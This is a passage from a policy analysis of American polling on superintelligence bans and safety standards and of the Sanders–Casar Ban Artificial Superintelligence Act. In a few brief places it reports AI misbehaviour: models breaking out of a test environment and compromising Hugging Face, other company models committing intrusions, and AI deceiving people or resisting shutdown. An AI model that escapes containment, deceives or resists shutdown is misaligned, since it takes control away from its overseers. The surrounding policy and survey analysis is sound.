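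The institute also publicised the finding that only 5% of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", and described them as the supporters of the status quo. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who gave no clear answer and about 11% who wanted development to continue through normal business processes. Those 11% may dislike a race, but they were content to leave the matter to companies, which is arguably closer to the status quo than wanting development to go as fast as possible. The combined 16% is therefore the better measure of support for carrying on as now. It is still small, and not far from the 23% of Americans who told Public First that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea.

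The full report also gives inconsistent figures for the bought-in share for Expert-level AI, with just under 10% in the executive summary and 17% in the detailed tables.

The survey also asked respondents to rate several approaches to governing advanced AI, each separately, so they could support approaches that conflict. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% (a separate result from the other 64%) supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. About as many supported drug-style regulation, with extensive testing before release, as supported heavy regulation. Software-style regulation was at least as popular as the pause. More than a third of respondents must therefore have supported both the drug and software models, although software companies can usually release a product without a regulator's approval. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported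 unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development had the most support in this group. These answers are good evidence that Americans want some oversight, but they give little indication of how much.

### Did the better informed want more caution?

The survey also tested respondents by asking whether AI could already do various things or when it would be able to. Bryson Gillette scored their answers out of 16. Of the 24% with high scores, 72% were not bought in to Superhuman AI, compared with 64% of those with moderate scores and 49% of the 15% with low scores. The 23-point gap between the top and bottom groups is too large to be chance, since sampling error would account for about 9 points even with a generous allowance for weighting.

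The institute concludes that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. That may be true, but the knowledge test could also have produced some of the pattern. It included questions on whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and respondents earned points for knowing that it already can. Someone who follows news about AI's dangers would do well on those questions and would also be more likely to oppose superintelligence. People who answer at random would tend to score badly and spread their answers evenly, which would lower the measured opposition among low scorers. In that group, 48% called human extinction a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers.

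Self-rated knowledge, however, was associated with less caution. Respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge made up 36% of the group that was bought in to Superhuman AI, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. People tend to be poor judges of their own expertise, and some of these respondents work in the industry. A test without questions about AI's misbehaviour would better show whether knowledge makes people more cautious.

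### How many would accept a superintelligence that scientists had proved safe?

The survey allows a rough estimate of whether meeting the October statement's first condition, scientific agreement on safety, would also meet its second, strong public buy-in. Suppose scientists did prove superintelligence safe and controllable, and everyone who had been waiting for that accepted it. Adding that group to the people already bought in gives:

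34% + 16% = 50%

If the entire ambiguous group also came round, acceptance would reach 66%. For Expert-level AI the same sums give 57% and 79%.

These figures depend on several assumptions. People who would allow development "only after" a proof of safety consider that proof necessary, but they might still object for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. The calculation also assumes that no one who answered "never" would change their mind. Some might, if the proof were convincing and the benefits were close at hand. If a third of them did, acceptance would rise from 50% to 60%. Finally, the calculation treats answers to a 2025 online questionnaire as a forecast of people's reactions to an event that may be years away.

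People would also have to trust whoever provided the proof. Asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured academic and non-profit AI researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists. In total, 69% chose AI researchers, international bodies or both. But one person in five trusted nobody, and distrust was most common among people who were unconvinced about superhuman AI. If a fifth of those waiting for proof refused to believe it, acceptance would fall from 50% to about 43%.

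So if superhuman AI were proven safe, between about two-fifths and two-thirds of American adults might accept it. That range includes an even split, which would be hard to call strong buy-in. On these figures, the second condition, strong public buy-in, adds something to the first, because scientists could be satisfied while half the country still objected.

Asked who should determine whether and how to develop each kind of AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Low scorers on the knowledge test put the companies first. None of these four groups is the public or an elected legislature. This suggests that many Americans would be comfortable with the statement's first condition on its own, but it does not rule out support for a public veto, since people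 may want experts to judge the risks and still want to be able to refuse the result.

Whether or not they wanted it, 67% of respondents thought that someone would develop Superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that governments or technical obstacles would prevent it.

### The February 2026 poll

The institute polled Americans again on 19 and 20 February 2026, for the launch of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles that it and other groups published in March. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until it has "strong public support" and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. 9% disagreed, and 22% did neither.

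The five-point difference between 64% and 69% doesn't show that opposition grew, because the first poll covered all adults and offered several positions, while the second covered likely voters and asked them to respond to one. The second poll is also less precise than its size suggests, though the Future of Life Institute was more candid about its margin of error than it was for the first. The toplines, *AI Principles* (2026), give a margin of 4.7 points, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would have one of 3.1. This implies a design effect of about 2.3, so the weighted answers are about as precise as those of 435 randomly chosen people.

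The bigger weakness is that voters saw a single statement in favour of a prohibition. The experiment by Cruz and colleagues suggests that on a poor opt-in panel, acquiescence might add about six points to agreement. If those six points moved to disagreement, support would still far outweigh opposition, at 63% to 15%, but the ratio would be about four to one rather than the nearly eight to one in the published figures.

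The institute reports how voters rated 19 statements in the same poll, on subjects from chatbots and children to companies' legal liability. Agreement ranged from 69% to 85% and was lowest for the prohibition on superintelligence.

The statement also combined two conditions, scientific consensus on safety and public support. Voters could agree with it because they cared only about safety or because they thought the public should have the final say. The poll therefore cannot show how many Americans want public support to be a requirement, the part of the October statement that most needed testing. The institute's list of highlights mentions only the scientific consensus.

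The institute did ask voters to choose between opposing statements about its broader principles. By the widest margin, 80% to 10%, they chose an approach that keeps humans in charge and holds companies accountable over fast progress with few heavy rules, in which markets decide what works. That majority included 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. The institute did not ask voters to choose between a prohibition on superintelligence and strict safety rules without a prohibition. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters choices of that kind in June 2026, they preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

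## The June 2026 survey that set a ban against safety standards

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by three to one, but they preferred a ban to no regulation by almost four to one.

### The sample

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, using opt-in panels from Cint, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.09 points, so the design effect is (4.2 / 3.09)², or about 1.85. The answers are therefore about as precise as those of 545 randomly chosen people.

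The weighting made large corrections to the raw sample. It cut the share of people who had not voted in the 2024 presidential election from 18% (184 people) to 5%, and roughly doubled the Hispanic share to 11%. Only 55 respondents were Hispanic, so the survey supports almost no conclusions about Hispanic voters as a group. People who failed attention checks also counted for less.

In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it reports that the results closely matched its own. This offers some reassurance about Cint's respondents, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so the comparison could not reveal errors that opt-in samples share.

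### Three pairings and one ranking

Every respondent answered three questions, each of which offered two of three policies and a "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute's toplines give the wording:

- "No regulation" meant that AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements". Users would bear "all responsibility for illegal activity", and the companies producing the models would face no new rules.
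- "Regulatory guardrails" meant that companies "would be mandated to implement safety measures and security standards" on their most advanced models. The guardrails had to "address extreme risks, including preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons", and also to stop AI from "evading human control".
- "Ban" meant that building "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal "for the time being". Companies could build such systems only "after more research has been conducted to prove" them safe.

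The guardrails amount to mandatory standards, and the ban is conditional. The AI Policy Institute's detailed tables (2026) break down the answers by party. The figures below are percentages, and the remaining voters were not sure.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
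| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Voters as a whole, and each party separately, put safety standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The pairwise votes were consistent with this order and did not form a cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Because the same people answered all three questions, the totals also limit how many can have ranked a ban first. In the last pairing, 63% of voters chose a ban over nothing, but only 21% chose a ban over standards. So at least 42% of voters, two-thirds of those who chose the ban in the last pairing, chose standards or "not sure" when standards were the alternative. A poll that offered only a ban or nothing would have reported 63% support for a ban, even though the ban was a second choice for most of those people.

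The institute draws much the same conclusion, writing that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative". But voters' second choice would matter if Congress passed no standards, or if the standards didn't work. The comparison would then again be between a ban and no regulation, and voters preferred the ban by 46 points.

Which groups seem keenest on a ban also depends on the alternative offered. Among both men and women, 21% chose a ban over safety standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose a ban, because more men were willing to leave AI unregulated. Graduates and non-graduates differed only when the alternative was standards, with 13% of graduates and 25% of non-graduates choosing a ban. In both groups, 63% chose a ban over no regulation.

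The institute's report describes partisan differences as "negligible" and gives the widest gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls. Its own tables contradict this. On a ban or no regulation, Democrats and Republicans were 17 points apart, and chance would account for only about 10 points between groups of that size, even allowing for the weighting. The parties do largely agree on standards. (The report's party chart is easy to misread, because each row prints the lower figure first, whichever party it belongs to.)

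### How 82% and 21% fit together

Earlier in the questionnaire, 82% agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" that they control them, and 8% disagreed. Read as support for a ban, that is about four times the 21% who preferred a ban to standards. Because the 82% and the 66% who chose standards add up to 148%, at least 48% of voters must have given both answers, which are not necessarily inconsistent.

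The main reason is that the two questions covered different systems. The statement was about AI smarter than humans, while the ban covered everything more powerful than the AI of June 2026, including a modest upgrade to an ordinary chatbot. Someone who wants a slightly better medical assistant but fears superintelligence should agree with the statement and reject the ban. The words "in existence" also set an odd threshold, because they counted models that had been built but not released to the public. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and had restricted it to a vetted group of partners. The ban would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone while forbidding anyone to build a more powerful model, however safe.

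The statement also did not mention a law, while the standards option included a requirement to stop AI from evading human control. A voter could reasonably see standards as the way to make companies demonstrate that control.

Finally, the 82% comes from an agree/disagree item. Just before it, respondents had judged a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful systems and that Congress should address it. Both that statement and acquiescence may have raised agreement, but a six-point correction like the one for the February poll would still leave 76% against 14%.

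The results of a poll without that format are consistent with this. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, so respondents did not simply call everything important. But respondents can rate a goal as important without giving anything up, and people who share the goal may disagree about whether it requires a ban.

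So most voters want proof of control before anyone builds AI smarter than humans, and most prefer standards to a freeze on all progress. The survey does not show whether they would prefer standards to a ban on superintelligence alone, which is what the October 2025 statement proposes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted 64% as not supporting superhuman AI, and 69% backed a prohibition in its later poll, but these results do not show it either because neither question offered strict standards as an alternative.

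### The same pattern with data centres

The institute also asked about data centres, a more familiar subject, and the options ranked in the same order as they had for AI itself. Support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. Respondents preferred regulated data centres to unregulated ones by 73% to 6%.

Regulated data centres beat the ban by only 47% to 38%, however, and chance alone could produce a lead of nearly eight points in a sample like this one. Democrats divided evenly, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred regulated data centres by 54% to 29%. The result may have been close partly because the guardrails applied to the AI systems rather than the buildings. They included safety and security requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers, but would do nothing about noise, water or electricity bills. Opposition to a local data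 centre still fell by 19 points, which suggests that some voters object to data centres partly because they object to AI.

The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates this result. It reports "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails and says that majorities of both parties would accept one. Those majorities come from a question that asked respondents to choose between a data centre with guardrails and an unregulated one, with no option to refuse both. When respondents could refuse, 47% accepted a data centre. People who prefer the better of two data centres may want neither, so treating their choice as support repeats, in the other direction, the error of treating a ban's 63% as enthusiasm for a ban.

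The pairings also help to interpret polls that offer no alternative. Draeger (2026), in *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, cites an Economist/YouGov poll that asked whether people would support or oppose a new data centre in their community. It found 60% opposed and 24% in favour, close to the 57% and 21% in the pairing with unregulated data centres. Similarly, respondents to YouGov's 2023 poll favoured preventing superintelligence by 63% to 16%, almost the same margin as the 63% to 17% by which voters chose a ban on AI over no regulation in 2026.

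The dates, samples and definitions differ, so the close match may be luck. But it would also be expected if people who are asked only about a ban assume the alternative is to do nothing. In that case, many of the high figures for prohibition in single-proposal polls include a large share of people who would prefer strict rules to a ban.

### "Slow" but not "stop"

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported compatible polling results in September 2026. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances, but pessimism about AI outweighed optimism overall.

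In both polls, people who had a milder option than stopping tended to take it. One poll offered a slowdown, while the other offered mandatory standards, whose effect on speed would depend on what they required. Standards that companies could meet in a week would hardly slow anyone down, while a requirement to prove that a model can't evade human control might hold up the most advanced systems for years. The AI Policy Institute did not offer slower development as a choice, so some of its 66% may have picked standards hoping they would slow development.

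The CBS finding is also about AI development as a whole. Someone can want AI development to continue more slowly and still want nobody to build superintelligence, so the finding is weak evidence against a ban limited to superintelligence.

### Did the options favour the middle?

The three pairings did not include arguments from supporters or critics, although the institute says that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". That description fits several other questions in the survey, which summarised what both sides say. The choice between standards and no regulation did not mention that standards might slow medical research or help China, and the choice between standards and a ban did not explain why some scientists think standards would fail.

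The wording also helped standards because it described them partly by their results, as guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control. But the institute's report arguing for regulation calls keeping advanced AI under human control "an unsolved problem". A voter who took the option at face value was choosing between a ban and a solution that may not exist. People who support a ban on superintelligence generally do so because they doubt that anyone has such a solution, so the question presupposed that their main argument was wrong.

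The ban would have stopped every company's next model, which probably reduced its support among people worried only about superintelligence. The toplines also list the winning option second in all three pairings, and in all three on data centres. The institute says it used "neutral ordering" but does not say whether it rotated the options. Order effects are unlikely to account for a lead of 45 points, but they could matter for a lead of nine.

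Other choices in the survey's design favoured the ban. The ban was temporary and would end with proof of safety, which makes it easier to accept than a permanent one. The standards also omitted jobs, which many people care about more than bioweapons. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and in the AP-NORC poll about as many people cared about protecting workers as about human control. A voter whose main fear was unemployment had no reason to prefer these standards to a ban. Adding job protections, as the institute did in its data-centre questions, might have widened the standards' lead.

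The no-regulation option was the weakest of the three, since it made users alone responsible for illegal activity and mentioned no benefits. Only 8% chose it over standards. Elsewhere in the survey, milder alternatives to government oversight did two to three times as well:

- 24% preferred standards that companies write and check themselves.
- 22% preferred voluntary government testing to required testing.
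- 20% preferred light-touch oversight, in which the government acts mainly after problems occur.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar figure from August 2026, when 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation and 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks. Regulation's lead thus falls from 70 points to 34 when the opposing option comes with a reason, though the two polls also differ in other ways. A majority still favours regulation, but the 78–8 result exaggerates its size.

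Hearing the opposing case does not seem to reverse that majority either. In a survey that the University of Maryland (2025) reported in August 2025, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress for regulating AI. No comparable survey has given voters the best arguments for and against a ban while also offering safety standards as an option.

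### What a fairer test would offer

A better survey would show respondents all the policies together and ask for a ranking. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* describes an earlier poll that came close. It presented four approaches to governing AI, and 80% preferred mandatory standards, while 24% preferred a non-restrictive approach. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently back more than one approach rather than having to choose.

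The list should include light regulation with its strongest justification, mandatory standards, a pause, and conditional and permanent bans. Supporters of each policy could write the case for it, and opponents the case against. The pollster should shuffle the order and ask half the sample these questions before any others about AI.

The pollster could separate fear of superintelligence from opposition to AI progress in general by randomly offering half the respondents a ban on systems that far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the other half a ban on anything stronger than today's models. If far more than 21% chose the first ban over safety standards, the breadth of the institute's ban would be a large part of why it lost. With 1,000 people in each half and the same design effect as in June, a difference of more than about six points between the halves would be unlikely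 to arise by chance.

The description of standards would need the most care, because it should state what happens when a company cannot meet them. Suppose the law forbade a developer to build a superintelligence until it had proved that the system would stay under human control. Voters would see this option described as safety standards, but it would ban superintelligence for as long as nobody had the proof. A law that let the company proceed after taking reasonable precautions could be described the same way, yet most of the 82% might well reject it.

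## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the polls around it

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI, and impose mandatory standards once the pause ends. Pollsters usually present these three policies as alternatives. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

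### What the bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also halt work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

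The bill's threshold for the pause is 10²⁵ operations, which a thousand H100 chips running at full speed would take about four months to perform. This is ten times the cap proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, exceeded that cap but took about half as much computation as the bill's threshold, so the pause would not have stopped them.

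The pause has no end date. A cabinet department needs money from Congress and a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so a president who disliked regulation could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The open-ended pause gives AI companies a reason to want the department running quickly, but a temporary pause could also last for years without anyone deciding that it should.

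Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Casar noted is also the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

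News reports differ on when, or whether, the sponsors introduced the bill. MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, but Sanders's office called the legislation "forthcoming" in a press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors released the text on 23 September. Stan describes this as the introduction, but Roll Call described the bill that afternoon as "as-yet unnumbered". Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, and normally refers it to a committee. Sanders's earlier bill for a moratorium on new data centres went through both steps on 25 March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). None of the September reports gives a number or committee for the superintelligence bill, so the release of its text does not prove that it was formally introduced.

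Congress has not passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Would it ban models already on sale?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill's text. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but they set different thresholds for general ability. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used similar language in a September 2025 bill, which Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises.

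| Proposal | Ability that counts as superintelligence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Permanent ban |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |
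| Hawley | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains, works alone for long periods and might modify itself to escape control | Government assessment |

The first Sanders–Casar definition could well have covered Astra, a model OpenAI released the same day, 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. An AGI system would match humans across a broad range of tasks. The definition also included systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a developer could not have avoided the ban just by switching some abilities off.

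The later definition is stricter because matching humans is no longer enough. But the accounts of the text do not specify which humans the regulator should compare models with, or on which tasks. Suppose a model beats the average adult at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks and the best specialists at 20. It exceeds human performance in most tasks if "human" means an average adult, but not if it means a specialist. The choice of tasks matters just as much, since models that excel at mathematics and programming still fail at some things people find easy.

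Another part of the bill might affect current models more directly. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey treated deception as something AI could already do. If any ability to deceive were enough to trigger the ban, it would cover many chatbots. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the regulator to watch for, and under Sanders and Casar's original summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a developer could fix a model and keep selling it.

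Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the sponsors clearly do not intend to outlaw ordinary chatbots. But researchers who could face 20 years in prison would want to know in advance whether the ban covered their next model, and nobody can measure a system's abilities before training it. The computing threshold for the pause is easier to apply because developers can calculate how much computing they will use beforehand. Hawley's definition is as broad as the sponsors', but covering too many systems would do less harm under his because developers would face an unnecessary assessment rather than criminal charges.

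### A permanent ban that Congress could repeal

Unlike the October 2025 statement, the Act sets no conditions for lifting its ban. Even if every scientist and every voter were satisfied, building superintelligence would still be illegal until Congress changed the law.

"Permanent" therefore means only that the ban has no built-in end. A later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, with the president's signature. The permanent ban is weaker than the statement's conditional one in that repeal would not require scientific agreement. A government eager to win a race with China could repeal the permanent ban while most researchers still thought superintelligence unsafe.

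Repeal would require a kind of indirect public consent, because voters choose the legislators. Those legislators would decide when the public has agreed, which the statement left unspecified. Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", but people outside the United States would have no say in a repeal.

### What 68% of voters supported

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and published the results on 9 September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. If each group had about 430 respondents and weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Annenberg's survey, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points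 between two groups. The nine-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is only slightly larger than that.

The poll came out two weeks before the bill's text, so respondents could not have been judging its final definition. According to Common Dreams, the question covered both a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligent programs. Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled because it asks about two things but allows only one answer.

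A voter who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban had to decide whether getting the pause mattered more than avoiding the ban. Some of the 68% may therefore dislike the ban, and some of the 25% may like the pause. If everyone who supported the proposal liked at least one of its two parts, the result guarantees only that the more popular part had the support of at least 34% of voters. Support for both parts could be far higher, and either part alone could be more popular than the package.

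Earlier surveys suggest that the pause raised support for the Act. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% of adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, but only 30% said that no one should ever develop superhuman AI. More people would probably accept a permanent ban in a yes-or-no question, because this survey also let them choose development after proof of safety. A poll could measure support for each part by asking a random third of its sample about the pause, another third about the ban, and the rest about both.

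The pause was also due to last until a regulator had rules, so people who mainly wanted rules had reason to say yes. The poll offered no third option, so someone who preferred standards could easily support the Sanders–Casar proposal as an improvement on the present. The AI Policy Institute's June survey found that many voters who would take a ban over no regulation do not choose it when standards are an option. The 68% is good evidence that voters would accept the package over doing nothing, but it can't show that they would choose it over a bill with standards and no ban.

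Later in September, Bryson Gillette, the firm behind the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, asked 1,000 registered voters specifically about superintelligence. It defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

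This question avoids the problem of the combined proposal, but it isn't about a ban either. People can oppose what a company does without wanting to make it a crime, and someone who distrusts companies might accept a government project. The 58% also doesn't mean that opposition had fallen from the 64% who did not support superhuman AI in 2025, because the 64% included everyone who wanted to wait for proof of safety.

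Polling on superintelligence may become harder. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". If his usage spreads, some respondents will take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on AI, and polls that don't define the term clearly will be hard to interpret.

### Lost benefits, China and the sponsors' replies

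The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, responded to the September announcement by calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He also argued that many of the worst risks were speculative and that safety research should proceed alongside development.

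Casar shares the hope of "medical breakthroughs" and replies that the bill would leave many AI systems alone. Researchers could keep using models below the computing threshold, unless those models fell under the definition of superintelligence. But Castro was talking about more capable systems, which the pause would stop, so Casar's reply only partly answers him. The amount of research lost would depend heavily on how long the new department took to open. A permanent ban would also rule out any cure that only a superintelligence could find.

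Castro weighs the "already tangible" benefits of AI against risks that remain speculative, but those benefits come from existing systems. The bill mainly concerns systems that do not exist, and their benefits are as speculative as their dangers. The sponsors point to recent incidents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models. These incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot fully control the AI they have now, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to overthrow anyone.

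Sanders and Casar also argue that the companies agreed long ago to the principle of stopping. OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. The argument supports the pause better than the ban, because the companies promised to stop only until safeguards caught up, not permanently.

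Castro's other objection is that China would keep going, so an American ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the risk. At least one Democrat shares this worry with the bill's Republican opponents. In February, when Sanders was calling for a moratorium on data centres, Representative Sam Liccardo wrote in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Liccardo, 2026) that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development" and that slowing down would let China write the rules.

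In response, Sanders cites the Cold War. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough to understand" that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Sanders thinks the United States can do the same with China. The precedent shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology. But a treaty binds both sides together, and the bill would bind American companies before China had agreed to any limits. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a reasonable argument against voluntary limits, but it does not address what China would do.

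The objection is strongest against a long pause. If the department wrote its rules within months, American companies could return to most advanced work under licence, whatever China did. For superintelligence itself, the objection depends on whether anyone could control it. If no one could, the first country to build it would gain no advantage.

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but at least one group that worries about superintelligence did not. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal on AI.

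### AI in the 2026 midterms

The polls show broad opposition to superintelligence among voters, and Mousicos suggests that fears about AI could influence the November 2026 midterms. The reported results of the Bryson Gillette survey do not establish this. Opposition affects an election only if people vote on the issue, and the results do not measure how much superintelligence mattered to voters.

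In polling reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more over the past year than any other and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. An issue that matters little on average can still decide the votes of a minority. The end of *Roe v. Wade*, for example, hurt Republicans badly.

Much of the concern was about jobs, and nearly four in five people in the same polling worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing them to AI. An AP-NORC poll cited by Cappelletti found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. A candidate could respond to either concern without mentioning superintelligence.

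Voters were also less pessimistic about AI than their opposition to superintelligence might suggest. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic research firm, surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March. It found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. Many people evidently wanted slower progress without expecting a bad outcome.

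Those who did care about AI had no obvious party to support. In an NBC News poll reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% said Democrats, while 33% said neither party was good at it and 24% said they were about the same. This gave both parties a reason to compete on the issue. By September, several possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed out plans. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, but neither measure was a ban on superintelligence.

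One candidate, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, did campaign on stopping AI development. He won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August 2026, partly by appealing to fears about data centres. In September he called for a pause on AI models and data-centre construction, arguing that even a 5% chance of catastrophe was too much. But people might vote for him because they oppose a local data centre, want slower AI development, or simply prefer a Democrat.

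The largest donations went to two groups that disagreed over how far to regulate AI, neither of which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. By February 2026 Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Brockman, among others, had raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic had given $20 million to a rival group that supported candidates who wanted safeguards.

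Campaigners also used polls to influence candidates. The AI Policy Institute surveyed voters in eight states, including Georgia, Michigan and North Carolina, for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. The institute's stated purpose is to educate policymakers about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI, and its sister organisation lobbies for such oversight. Candidates can see from the poll that guardrails are popular, but supporting them will win few votes if voters choose on other grounds.

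### Why the rival bills regulate

The main frontier AI bills of late 2026 would regulate advanced AI without banning superintelligence, and other proposals are milder still. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. Common Dreams reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Hawley's bill would have the government assess advanced systems. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a bill to study whether AI might develop its own objectives.

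Britain has a bill closer to the Sanders–Casar approach. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

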